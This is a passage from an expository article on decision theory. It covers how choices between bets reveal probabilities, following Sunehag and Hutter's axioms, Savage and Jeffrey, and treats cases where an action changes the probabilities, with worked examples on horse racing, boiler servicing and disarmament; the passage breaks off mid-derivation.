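# Choosing between bets when the choice affects the probabilities

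## Bets, outcomes and environments that respond to action

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result is uncertain. Under its standard rule, a decision maker lists the things that might happen, gives each a probability, works out how good the result of each choice would be in each case, and takes the choice with the highest probability-weighted average. The rule uses the same probabilities for every choice. This works for someone betting on a horse race from the stands, because her bet doesn't affect how the horses run. But a trainer's choices affect her horse's chance of winning, and a homeowner who boards up the windows before a storm changes how likely they are to break. Such cases raise the question of what should replace the single probability distribution.

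### A bet in numbers

Suppose three horses are running, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and exactly one will win. Each possible winner is an *outcome*, one of the mutually exclusive events on which payment depends. A *bet* is a list of payoffs, one for each outcome. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) call such a list a contract and write it x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where xⱼ is the reward if the j-th outcome occurs. For example, a ticket that gains $4 if Ash wins and loses $3 otherwise is the bet (4, −3, −3).

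Take a bettor who puts the three horses' chances at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The *expected value* of her ticket is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.5

A second ticket, (−2, 5, −1), pays off if Birch wins. Its expected value is −1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so she should prefer the first. In general, the expected value of a bet x is E(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ, and she takes the bet with the largest E. The probabilities pᵢ are the same for every bet because holding a ticket doesn't affect the race.

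These probabilities are the bettor's own. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, the economist Edi Karni (2017) traces the idea of measuring them to Émile Borel and Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. He writes that they proposed to infer how likely a person thinks an event is from the odds she will offer or accept on it, provided that people can observe whether the event happens and so settle the bet. If her choices between bets meet a few consistency conditions, they determine a single set of probabilities.

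Dollars only stand in for what she cares about. *Utility* is a number for how good a result is to the decision maker, and it need not be proportional to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows one way to measure it, using three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4; if they have utilities 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the lottery determines Bangkok's utility. Expected utility is then the same weighted sum as before, with utilities in place of dollars.

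Sunehag and Hutter assume that the rewards are given and already in the right units. This assumption does little harm for small bets on a race. It is harder to justify for insurance, because a sum of money may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, or less to someone too ill to enjoy it.

### Training the horse

Now give the bettor a stable. Before the race she can put Birch through extra training, at a cost of 1 dollar, and she believes that this would move the three horses' chances from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). An *action* is what the decision maker does, here training Birch or leaving him alone. An *option* is an action together with the bet that comes with it. She has four options, with these expected values before the cost of training:

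| Action | Ticket on Ash (4, −3, −3) | Ticket on Birch (−2, 5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Birch alone | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Train Birch | −0.9 | 2.3 |

Training Birch and backing him is worth 1.3 after the cost, more than any other option. No single set of probabilities could have produced this table, because a single set would give each ticket the same value in both rows. Here even the ranking of the two tickets reverses between rows.

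The action and the bet are separate, even though she chooses them together, because buying the ticket is not what makes Birch faster. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, insists on this separation and illustrates it with a manager who bets on promotions. The manager has *control* over her own employee's promotion, meaning she can make it happen with any probability from 0 to 1. She has only *influence* over the promotion of a colleague's employee, where she can put in a word and move the probability anywhere between, say, 1/4 and 3/4. She cannot affect some other promotions at all, perhaps because she does not know the manager concerned.

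The bet still affects what happens through her incentives. If this manager stands to win 100 dollars when her employee gets the promotion, she has a reason to promote him, and swapping the payoffs gives her a reason not to. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and the standard case is fire insurance. A policy is a bet that pays if the house burns. A generous policy may make the owner careless or, in extreme cases, tempt him to start the fire, and then the probability the insurer used to set the premium is wrong.

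### Savage's states, acts and consequences

Most modern work on choice under uncertainty starts from a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, second edition) begins with "the world", meaning whatever the person is uncertain about. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

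Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. The cook must either use the sixth egg or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
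| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act. Savage defines an act by its consequences in each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. This makes a Savage act very close to a bet, with payoffs such as an omelet or a dirty saucer. Baccelli calls it a bet and reserves the word "action" for whatever changes the probabilities.

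The framework stretches further than the table suggests. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage's answer is to split each state in two according to the answer, which makes four. One decision may also lead to another, as when the omelet is ruined and breakfast has to come from somewhere. Here he replaces "break it into the bowl" with several longer acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster. A whole chain of decisions becomes a single choice of plan. (He thought it ridiculous to plan an entire life this way, and doubted that anyone could plan even a picnic.)

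The cook's choice of saucer does not affect whether the egg is rotten, and Savage's framework relies on this kind of independence. In *Decision Problems*, Bradley explains that Savage's states must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. Independence fails easily. For example, a person deciding whether to buy health insurance might use "good health" and "poor health" as her states, but if being insured makes her less careful, buying the policy changes the probability of good health. She can sometimes restore independence by describing the states differently, though Bradley warns that this may be very hard.

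Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. The boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not. The year afloat has utility 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't, while staying home has utility 100 either way. Going has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so it is the better choice. Thoma describes the states as conditions outside the chooser's control. But if a nearby shipyard could refit the boat and raise the chance of seaworthiness to 0.9, going after a refit would have expected utility 182, minus the cost of the work. Seaworthiness would then no longer meet Savage's condition for a state, because the chooser could affect its probability.

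Whether something counts as a state therefore depends on who is choosing and what she can do. Bradley explains the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's approach with the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who believes in his rain dance. One decision can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, describes women who may carry a mutation in the gene BRCA1 or BRCA2, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Removing the ovaries lowers that risk but does not affect whether a woman has the mutation. Karni calls outcomes such as cancer "effects". Like Savage's states, they determine what a bet pays, but the decision maker's actions may influence them.

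### Passive and reactive environments

Sunehag and Hutter formally distinguish the two situations for choices that may span many steps. Their *passive environment* is a fixed sequence of outcomes that does not depend on the decision maker, who sees them one at a time. They also write it as a function ν that takes any finite string of outcomes j₁, …, jₜ and returns 1 if the sequence begins with that string and 0 otherwise.

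A *reactive environment* is a tree whose branches are actions and whose nodes each carry an outcome. At every step the decision maker picks a branch and sees the outcome at the next node. As a function, ν now takes a string of alternating actions and outcomes, a₁j₁, …, aₜjₜ, and returns 1 exactly when those actions would produce those outcomes.

A trainer faces a tree of this kind when deciding each week whether to gallop or rest a horse, then learning at the end of the week whether it is fit or lame. In one possible tree, a week of galloping leaves the horse fit and a second week of galloping leaves it lame, while rest in either week keeps it fit. Here ν is 1 for "gallop, fit, gallop, lame" and 0 for "gallop, fit, gallop, fit". In another tree, the horse is tougher and these two values are swapped. Neither definition contains a probability, since ν is always 0 or 1. The uncertainty is about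 which sequence or tree one is in.

The passive case is a special case of the reactive one. If all the nodes at the same depth carry the same outcome, the decision maker's choice of branches doesn't affect the outcomes, and the tree can be reduced to a single line. Otherwise, there is much more to have beliefs about. Over ten weeks, a passive environment contains ten outcomes, while the trainer's tree contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different paths, only one of which she will take.

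A person who chooses an action also never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. In an example from Karni's 2017 paper, a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. By contrast, anyone who has watched a race knows what every ticket on it would have paid, including the tickets nobody bought.

Later choices in a tree can depend on what has happened so far, so the agent chooses a *policy*, a plan that fixes an action for every history of actions and observations. A policy is like Savage's plan for the ruined omelet, except that the outcomes may depend on the policy.

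### Who has worked on the problem

Three groups of researchers approached the problem with different purposes and largely different vocabularies. Among statisticians and philosophers, Savage wanted to found statistics on personal probability, while Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 dropped the demand for independence and let the probability of a state vary with the act. Economists reached the problem through insurance and effort. Karni credits Jacques Drèze with the pioneering attempt in 1961, and James Mirrlees studied contracts with an agent whose behaviour is unobservable, as in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999). Karni himself wants to infer people's beliefs about the effects of their actions from their choices. Sunehag and Hutter work on learning agents, where a bet can represent the reward structure of a whole task, such as that of a cleaning robot that gains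 reward for collecting dust, loses it for falling down the stairs, and has to recharge its battery in time to collect more.

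## How choices between bets reveal fixed probabilities

The bettor at the races started with probabilities and used them to rank her tickets. Ramsey proposed the reverse, working out her probabilities from the tickets she accepts and turns down. Sunehag and Hutter prove that this works in passive environments if her choices meet four conditions, and most of the proof is geometry.

### Four conditions on accepting bets

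Someone offers the decision maker a bet x = (x₁, …, xₘ). She may find it acceptable, rejectable or both, where "both" means that she doesn't mind either way. Let Z be the set of bets she finds acceptable. Sunehag and Hutter call her rational if she meets these conditions:

- *Completeness*: every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both.
- *Symmetry*: x is acceptable exactly when −x is rejectable.
- *Combination*: if x and y are in Z, and λ and γ are numbers no smaller than zero, then λx + γy is in Z.
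- *Sure gains*: if xₖ ≥ 0 for every outcome k, then x is in Z. If xₖ < 0 for every k, then x is not in Z.

The bet −x is the position of whoever sold x. If x is the ticket (4, −3, −3) on Ash, then −x is (−4, 3, 3). Under symmetry, a bettor who finds a ticket rejectable must be willing to sell it on the same terms. Combination means she would also take an acceptable ticket at double the stake, or two acceptable tickets together.

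Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, changed the wording slightly. They list the accepted and rejected bets as two separate sets and require λ and γ to be strictly positive. They also weaken the condition on sure gains so that it covers only bets that pay something in every outcome. She must find such a bet acceptable and not rejectable. For example, a free ticket, (1, 0, 0), pays $1 if Ash wins. She must find it acceptable under the 2011 wording, but under the 2015 wording she may turn it down if she is certain that Ash will lose.

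The 2015 paper also states that only the zero bet, which never pays or costs anything, can be both acceptable and rejectable, but this doesn't follow from the four conditions. Someone who accepts every bet with an expected value of zero or more satisfies all four, and she would take either side of a $1 bet on a coin she thinks is fair.

### From accepted bets to probabilities

If the payoffs depend only on whether Ash wins, one can draw the argument on paper. Each bet is a point in the plane, with the payoff if Ash wins on the horizontal axis and the payoff if he loses on the vertical axis. The upper right quarter holds the sure gains, which she accepts, and the lower left quarter holds the sure losses, which she rejects. The other two quarters hold the gambles, which gain in one outcome and lose in the other.

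By combination, if she accepts one point, she accepts the whole ray from the origin through it, and if she accepts two rays, she accepts everything between them. Her accepted bets therefore form a wedge with its tip at the origin. By symmetry, her rejected bets form the same wedge rotated 180 degrees. By completeness, the two wedges together cover the plane, so each must cover at least half of it. A wedge wider than a half-plane would let her combine accepted bets into a sure loss. So Z is a half-plane, except possibly for some points on its edge, and the edge is a straight line through the origin.

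The slope of the line determines her probability. If p is her probability that Ash wins, the line consists of the bets with p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂ = 0, and she accepts the bets above it. Suppose she accepts (2, −1) and rejects (1, −1). Accepting the first bet means that 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, so p is at least 1/3. Rejecting the second means that p − (1 − p) ≤ 0, so p is at most 1/2. Offering her the bet (3, −2), which breaks even at p = 2/5, narrows the range to between 2/5 and 1/2 if she accepts it, or between 1/3 and 2/5 if she rejects it.

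Accepting the offer (1 − q, −q) amounts to buying a $1 ticket on Ash for q dollars, and its expected value is p − q. She buys at any price below p and refuses at any price above it, so an observer can estimate p as precisely as he likes by varying the price.

With m outcomes, the plane becomes an m-dimensional space and the line becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The proof then goes like this:

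1. By combination, Z is a *convex cone*, the general version of the wedge. By symmetry, the rejected bets form the cone −Z.
2. The interiors of the two cones don't overlap. If some bet x lay inside both, then −x would also lie inside both, and so would the point halfway between them, which is the zero bet. A small ball around the zero bet would then consist entirely of accepted bets. Scaling the ball up would make every bet acceptable, including the sure losses.
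3. Two convex open sets that don't overlap have a hyperplane between them (a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem). Here it passes through the origin, because the zero bet is both acceptable and rejectable.
4. By completeness there is no gap between the cones, so she accepts everything strictly on one side of the hyperplane.
5. Let p = (p₁, …, pₘ) be the *normal vector*, the arrow at right angles to the hyperplane that points to the accepted side. No pᵢ can be negative. If p₁ were, a bet with a huge gain on the first outcome and tiny gains on the rest would fall on the rejected side, although it is a sure gain.
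6. The pᵢ aren't all zero, so dividing each by their total makes them sum to 1.

The result is a unique list of probabilities for which

{x : Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0}.

She accepts every bet with positive expected value and none with negative expected value. The conditions leave mostly open whether she accepts bets with an expected value of exactly zero. Conversely, anyone who picks a probability distribution and accepts the bets with expected value of at least zero meets all four conditions.

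The proof doesn't require her to think about probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter call the probabilities implicit because the decision maker might be a person, a dog, a computer or a set of rules, and might reach its decisions without using them.

### Choosing between two bets

So far she has only said yes or no to one bet at a time. To extend the result to choices, Sunehag and Hutter define preferring x to y as finding the bet x − y acceptable. The ticket on Ash was (4, −3, −3) and the ticket on Birch was (−2, 5, −1). Their difference, (6, −8, −2), is what she would gain or lose in each outcome by swapping the Birch ticket for the Ash ticket. At her probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the swap is worth 3 − 2.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she makes it.

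Subtracting the tickets' expected values, 0.5 − 0.3, gives the same number. This always works, because E(x − y) = E(x) − E(y). So she prefers whichever bet has the higher expected value, and from a longer list she picks the bet with the highest. Her preferences are also transitive. If she would swap y for x and z for y, then combination requires her to accept (x − y) + (y − z), which is x − z.

The subtraction makes sense only because one race settles both tickets, and it fails when the choice changes the race.

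### Sure losses

Sunehag and Hutter describe their theory as formalizing and extending the betting arguments of Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In these arguments, a person names a price for each ticket and is willing to buy or sell at that price. In an example from Hajek, a person with a credence of 1/2 in heads would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents. Philosophers call a collection of trades at her own prices a *Dutch book* if it guarantees her a net loss.

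The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its negation. For each, she buys a ticket that pays $1 if it is true, at 51 cents a ticket, or $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket will win, so she gets back only $1. If both credences were 0.49, a bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for 98 cents, and she would owe $1 whatever happened. She avoids both losses only if her two credences sum to 1.

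The four conditions already contain this argument. Buying the two tickets at 51 cents each means accepting (0.49, −0.51) and (−0.51, 0.49). By combination she must accept their sum, (−0.02, −0.02), which the condition on sure gains forbids. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the converse also holds. If her prices are probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any collection of them. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so there can't be one.

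Adding the prices of separate bets to get a total requires an assumption, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the *Package Principle*: if she ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. Combination plays the same role in Sunehag and Hutter's theory. De Finetti assumes that the bettor has a single price at which she will both buy and sell, whereas Sunehag and Hutter derive that price from her yes-or-no answers.

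### Bets that the track calls off

Conditional probabilities come from the same choices. Suppose the ground may be wet or dry on the day of the race, so that an outcome is now a pair, such as "wet, Birch wins". The theorem gives her a probability for each pair:

| | Ash wins | Birch wins | Cedar wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

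An ordinary ticket on the winner pays the same in both kinds of weather, so only the column totals matter, and these are her earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the track also sells a ticket on Ash that it cancels if the ground is dry. This ticket pays (4, −3, −3) in the wet row and zero in the dry row. Its expected value is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.5, so she turns it down, although she accepts the ordinary ticket on Ash.

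Dividing the wet row by its total gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At these probabilities the Ash ticket is worth −0.5 / 0.4 = −1.25. Dividing by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so the rescaled row leads to the same decisions about every ticket of this kind. Sunehag and Hutter define the conditional probability of i given j this way:

Pr(i | j) = Pr(i, j) / Pr(j)

Bayes' rule follows because Pr(j)·Pr(i | j) and Pr(i)·Pr(j | i) both equal Pr(i, j). If she gave wet ground a probability of zero, every ticket that depended on it would be worth zero to her, so the expected values would not determine any conditional probabilities.

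Sunehag and Hutter define learning as conditioning, so that after seeing wet ground she bets with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The four conditions don't establish this by themselves, because she decides about the called-off tickets before seeing the ground, and those decisions don't determine how she bets afterwards. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing this gap in 1967. As long as her new credences are probabilities, no set of bets based on them guarantees her a loss, however she arrived at them.

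A bookmaker who knows her plans in advance can do better. Suppose she intends to keep her credence in Ash at 0.5 even if the ground is wet. Today he pays her 25 cents for a $1 ticket on Ash that is called off if the ground is dry, and he sells her, for 4 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if it is wet. She considers both prices fair. If the ground is dry, she loses 4 cents. If it is wet, he sells her a $1 ticket on Ash for 50 cents. The payouts on the two Ash tickets cancel out, so she loses 25 cents on them, gains 6 cents on the weather ticket, and is down 19 cents overall. This gives her a reason not to *plan* to depart from conditioning. The argument has less force against someone who changes her mind without planning to, because no bookmaker could have arranged the early trades around the change.

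### Completeness

Completeness requires a person to rank any two bets, even if only as equally good, however strange the bets are. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) points out that people often can't do this. Someone may be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star, or may find two investment portfolios too complicated to rank even though money is all she cares about. Neth cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that a perfectly rational person can violate it.

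Without completeness, the proof leaves a gap between the two cones. If the bettor accepts (2, −1), rejects (1, −1) and has no view on the bets in between, then every value of p from 1/3 to 1/2 fits her choices.

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter reply that completeness is more a description of the setting than an assumption, because an agent offered a bet must either take it or not. This is true, but the difficulty then lies in symmetry. A cautious bettor who rejects (3, −2) because she has no idea of Ash's chances will reject (−3, 2) for the same reason, and these two answers satisfy completeness. Under symmetry, however, rejecting (3, −2) commits her to accepting (−3, 2), and having to choose doesn't make that reasonable. Sunehag and Hutter relax symmetry later in the paper, which allows an agent to have several probability distributions at once.

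Another defence limits the theorem's claim. The 2011 paper grants that a decision maker with a single task may not need probabilities. Someone choosing between two equally good and equally cheap pizza companies only has to think that one is more likely to deliver on time. She needs numerical probabilities when she has to be ready for any bet on the delivery. Neth also starts from comparisons. If a person would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, he infers that she considers the first event at least as probable as the second, and he constructs a unique probability function from such comparisons. His method allows her to find most options incomparable.

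### Payoffs in money and in utility

Combination is implausible if the payoffs are dollars. Suppose someone has $100, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she is offered bets on a coin she believes is fair. The bet (30, −20) gives her an expected utility of (√130 + √80)/2 ≈ 10.2. Refusing leaves her at √100 = 10, so she accepts. At five times the stakes, the bet (150, −100) gives her only √250/2 ≈ 7.9, so she refuses. Both choices are reasonable, but she has accepted a bet and refused a multiple of it. An observer who treated dollars as utility would also get her beliefs wrong. He would conclude from the small bet that her probability of winning is at least 2/5 and from the large one that it is at most 2/5, when it is actually 1/2.

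The usual remedy is to keep the stakes small, where a dollar is worth about the same whether she is winning or losing it, or to measure utility first. Ramsey took the second course. The previous section used a lottery with known chances to measure the utility of a trip to Bangkok, and Ramsey's method runs the other way, from known utilities to an unknown probability. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a bet that sends her to Cardiff if an event E happens and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. Then

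p(E) = (u(Bangkok) − u(Amsterdam)) / (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)).

This equals 3/4 whether the utilities are 3/4, 0 and 1 or 4, 1 and 5, so the arbitrary choice of scale doesn't affect the result.

Measuring utilities without already knowing some probabilities seems circular. Ramsey avoided this by looking for an event E with probability 1/2. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but doesn't care whether she gets Cardiff if E happens and Amsterdam if it doesn't, or the reverse. Then she must think E is as likely as not. Her choices between bets on E show whether two differences in utility are equal, and we can build a utility scale from enough equal differences.

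Neth objects that this requires a great many grades of value. For every event there must be a prize exactly as good as the bet on it, so Ramsey can't assign probabilities to someone who only distinguishes good from bad. The problem doesn't arise for an artificial agent whose designer has written down the rewards, the case Sunehag and Hutter mainly have in mind.

### People who break the conditions

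A correct utility scale still isn't enough to measure credences from bets if the person doesn't maximise expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes Bob, who values money linearly and believes that a coin is fair. Bob will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, because he gives bad outcomes extra weight. Ramsey's method would put his credence in heads at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Suppose someone offers Bob a heads ticket for 30 cents and then a tails ticket for 30 cents. He refuses each, although the two together would cost 60 cents and are certain to pay $1. This breaks the Package Principle, since he values the tickets at $1 as a pair but at only 20 cents in total when they are offered separately. He misses a sure gain but doesn't suffer a sure loss, because he never sells either ticket cheaply.

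Neth shows that part of Ramsey's method still works for Bob. If Bob doesn't care whether the $1 prize is on heads or tails, he must consider them equally likely, however much he dislikes risk. We can then use events of known probability to measure his attitude to risk and separate it from his beliefs.

Actual people break the conditions in a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Both of Neth's papers discuss it. One can set it out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

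| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of U, then the difference bets A − B and C − D are both (0, 1 − U, 1). Someone who accepts this bet in one case must accept it in the other, whatever U is, so preferring A to B and D to C is inconsistent with choosing by differences.

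Sunehag and Hutter accept that theories like theirs don't describe human behaviour well, and think they are better suited to setting a standard or designing artificial agents. Neth sees a problem with using such theories to give advice. To tell someone to maximise expected utility, an adviser needs to know that person's probabilities. If her choices meet the theorem's conditions, she is already maximising expected utility. If they don't, the theorem assigns her no probabilities, so the advice has no content. Some philosophers reply that the only advice is to obey the axioms. This advice is limited but has some use, because a bettor who trusts her judgment of simple tickets can work out her probabilities from those judgments and apply them to a bet too complicated to judge directly.

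### Infinitely many outcomes

If the list of outcomes is infinite, as when one bets on how many tosses a coin will need to land heads, the kind of probability depends on which bets the decision maker must judge. Sunehag and Hutter first consider bets whose payoffs shrink towards zero along the list, a space called c₀. Her probabilities are then *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of an infinite set of outcomes is the sum of the probabilities of its members. (The proof here also assumes that a limit of acceptable bets is acceptable, because otherwise the two cones may have no interiors to separate.) If she must judge every bounded bet, the space ℓ^∞, the conditions guarantee only *finite additivity*, where probabilities add up for finitely many sets at a time. She might, for example, value each bet at the limit its payoffs approach. A ticket that always pays $1 would then be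 worth $1 to her, but one that pays $1 on the first million outcomes and nothing afterwards would be worth nothing, so every single outcome would have probability zero. Sunehag and Hutter exclude this by requiring her decision on a bet to match her decision on all sufficiently long truncations of it. Countable additivity also returns if she must judge a still larger space that includes some unbounded bets, but her probabilities must then shrink fast enough to keep the expected values finite.

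## Giving each action its own probabilities

The previous section compared two tickets by subtracting one from the other, which works because a single race settles both. If the choice affects the outcome, this method can make the worse option look better, whatever probabilities the decision maker starts with.

### A boiler that is worth servicing

Suppose a service costs the owner of a boiler $60 and a breakdown costs her $1,000. Her payoffs for the winter are:

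| Action | Breakdown | No breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Service the boiler | −1,060 | −60 |
| Leave it alone | −1,000 | 0 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives (60, 60). This is a sure gain, so the four conditions require her to accept it and leave the boiler alone, whatever she believes about the boiler. If she gives a breakdown the same probability p whether or not she services the boiler, servicing it is worth −60 − 1,000p and leaving it alone is worth −1,000p, which is $60 more.

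The argument relies on *dominance*, the rule to choose an option that pays more in every outcome. Titelbaum points out in a textbook chapter on decision theory that anyone who follows Savage's formula also follows this rule, so the formula is reliable only in problems where dominance is reliable too.

People service boilers because it makes breakdowns less likely. Suppose the probability of a breakdown is 0.05 with a service and 0.20 without one. Then the expected values are

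service: 0.05 × (−1,060) + 0.95 × (−60) = −110

leave alone: 0.20 × (−1,000) + 0.80 × 0 = −200

and servicing is better by $90. Dominance compares a serviced boiler that breaks down with an unserviced one that breaks down, so it leaves out the breakdowns that the service prevents.

Let p₁ be the probability of a breakdown with a service and q₁ the probability without. Servicing is better when −60 − 1,000p₁ > −1,000q₁, which means that

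q₁ − p₁ > 60 / 1,000 = 0.06.

Only the size of the reduction in the probability of a breakdown matters. A service that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85 isn't worth $60, but one that lowers it from 0.07 to zero is. Here the reduction is 0.15, so she should pay up to $150. At $60, the service is worth buying if a breakdown costs more than $400.

### When dominance is safe

Let x and p be the payoffs and probabilities with a service, and y and q those without. The advantage of leaving the boiler alone splits into two sums:

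Σ qᵢyᵢ − Σ pᵢxᵢ = Σ qᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

The first sum, $60 here, is the difference in payoffs when the outcome stays the same, which is the part used in dominance reasoning. The second is the effect of changing the probabilities, which is 0.15 × (−$1,060) + (−0.15) × (−$60) = −$150. The total is −$90.

Dominance is safe whenever the second sum can't outweigh the first. If the action doesn't affect the probabilities, the second sum is zero, as in the passive case. Dominance is also safe if the action's influence favors the dominant option. For example, a clumsy mechanic might loosen old fittings and make a breakdown more likely, which would give the owner a second reason to skip the service. The probabilities don't matter at all if the worst payoff of one option is at least as good as the best payoff of the other. If a service cost $1,000, the owner could never lose by skipping it,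 because even a breakdown would cost her no more than the service.

### Disarmament

The classic case of the failure is an argument for nuclear disarmament that Jeffrey examined in *The Logic of Decision*. Either there will be a war or there won't. If there is one, a country without nuclear weapons will suffer less than it would in a nuclear exchange. If there isn't, it will have saved the cost of the weapons. So it should disarm.

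Jeffrey replied that the argument needs an extra premise, namely that war is equally likely whichever policy the country adopts. Anyone who believes in deterrence denies this. Some made-up utilities show how much depends on it:

| Policy | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −80 | 10 |

If the probability of war is 0.1 with the weapons and 0.3 without them, keeping them has an expected utility of −10 and disarming has −17. A supporter of disarmament could accept that weapons deter attacks but argue that they raise the risk of accidental war by the same amount. This would restore the missing premise. With these numbers, a smaller increase would be enough, because disarming is better whenever the probability of war with the weapons is above 0.17.

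### Two diagnoses

The trouble arises even when people aren't asked for exact probabilities, as an example from the philosopher Jason Konek shows. In a seminar for a society that studies imprecise probability, Konek considered someone who can buy protection for 10 against a loss of 400. The payoffs are (−410, −10) with protection and (−400, 0) without. Konek's theory lets a person decline to judge most bets, and the bets she accepts may form a narrow cone instead of a half-space. But every such cone contains the sure gains, so even the least opinionated person must accept the difference between the two options, (10, 10), and go unprotected.

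Savage's defenders say the problem is badly posed, because he requires states to be independent of acts and "breakdown" isn't. *Lecture 3*, from a summer school on mathematical philosophy in Munich, raises a difficulty for this reply. In its example, a student chooses between going to a festival and studying for an exam, and the festival is more fun whether or not she passes. Savage can object that passing is the wrong kind of state, but if the independence he requires is probabilistic, his framework has no good way to express it. He assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so his theory has no probability of passing given that she studies.

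Jeffrey thought the formula uses the wrong probabilities. In his chapter *Decision*, he values an act A at E(u | A), the utility one expects given that one does A. Some courses now teach this formula as standard. *Making decisions* (2025), a chapter of an online course, weights the utility of each outcome by its probability given the decision, and adds that in some tasks this probability doesn't depend on the decision. In the chapter's main example, a company picks one of three advertisements for a user whose income it doesn't know. Showing someone an advertisement doesn't change his income, so the company can use the same probabilities, 0.833 for a low income and 0.167 for a high one, to calculate the expected revenue of all three.

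To use either formula, we must already have the action-dependent probabilities. In the passive case we inferred the bettor's probabilities from her choices, so we should ask whether we can do the same for the boiler owner.

### Treating two actions as two environments

Sunehag and Hutter answer this by treating the decision as a choice between two environments, one in which the owner services the boiler and one in which she doesn't. Each environment is passive because she has no influence on it after she chooses. They call her an *active decision maker* and represent her by the set of pairs (x, y) for which she would choose the first environment with bet x over the second with bet y. The two environments needn't have the same list of outcomes.

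To say when such choices are rational, Sunehag and Hutter imagine that we observe one outcome from each environment. Let i be the outcome with a service and j the outcome without. They define preferring "service with x" to "leave alone with y" as finding a certain bet on the pair (i, j) acceptable. This bet pays

xᵢ − yⱼ.

The bet that failed was xᵢ − yᵢ, with the same outcome in both places. The new one allows the boiler to break down in one environment and not in the other. Its payoffs are no longer all on one side of zero:

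| Outcome with a service | Outcome without | Payoff xᵢ − yⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Breakdown | −60 |
| Breakdown | No breakdown | −1,060 |
| No breakdown | Breakdown | 940 |
| No breakdown | No breakdown | −60 |

The third row is where the service prevents a breakdown, and it makes up for the others if the owner thinks it likely enough.

A pair of outcomes is just a more complicated outcome, like "wet, Birch wins" in the previous section. If her judgments of bets on pairs meet the four conditions, the passive theorem gives her a probability rᵢⱼ for each pair, and she accepts a bet when its expected value is positive. The expected value of the bet above is

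Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ,

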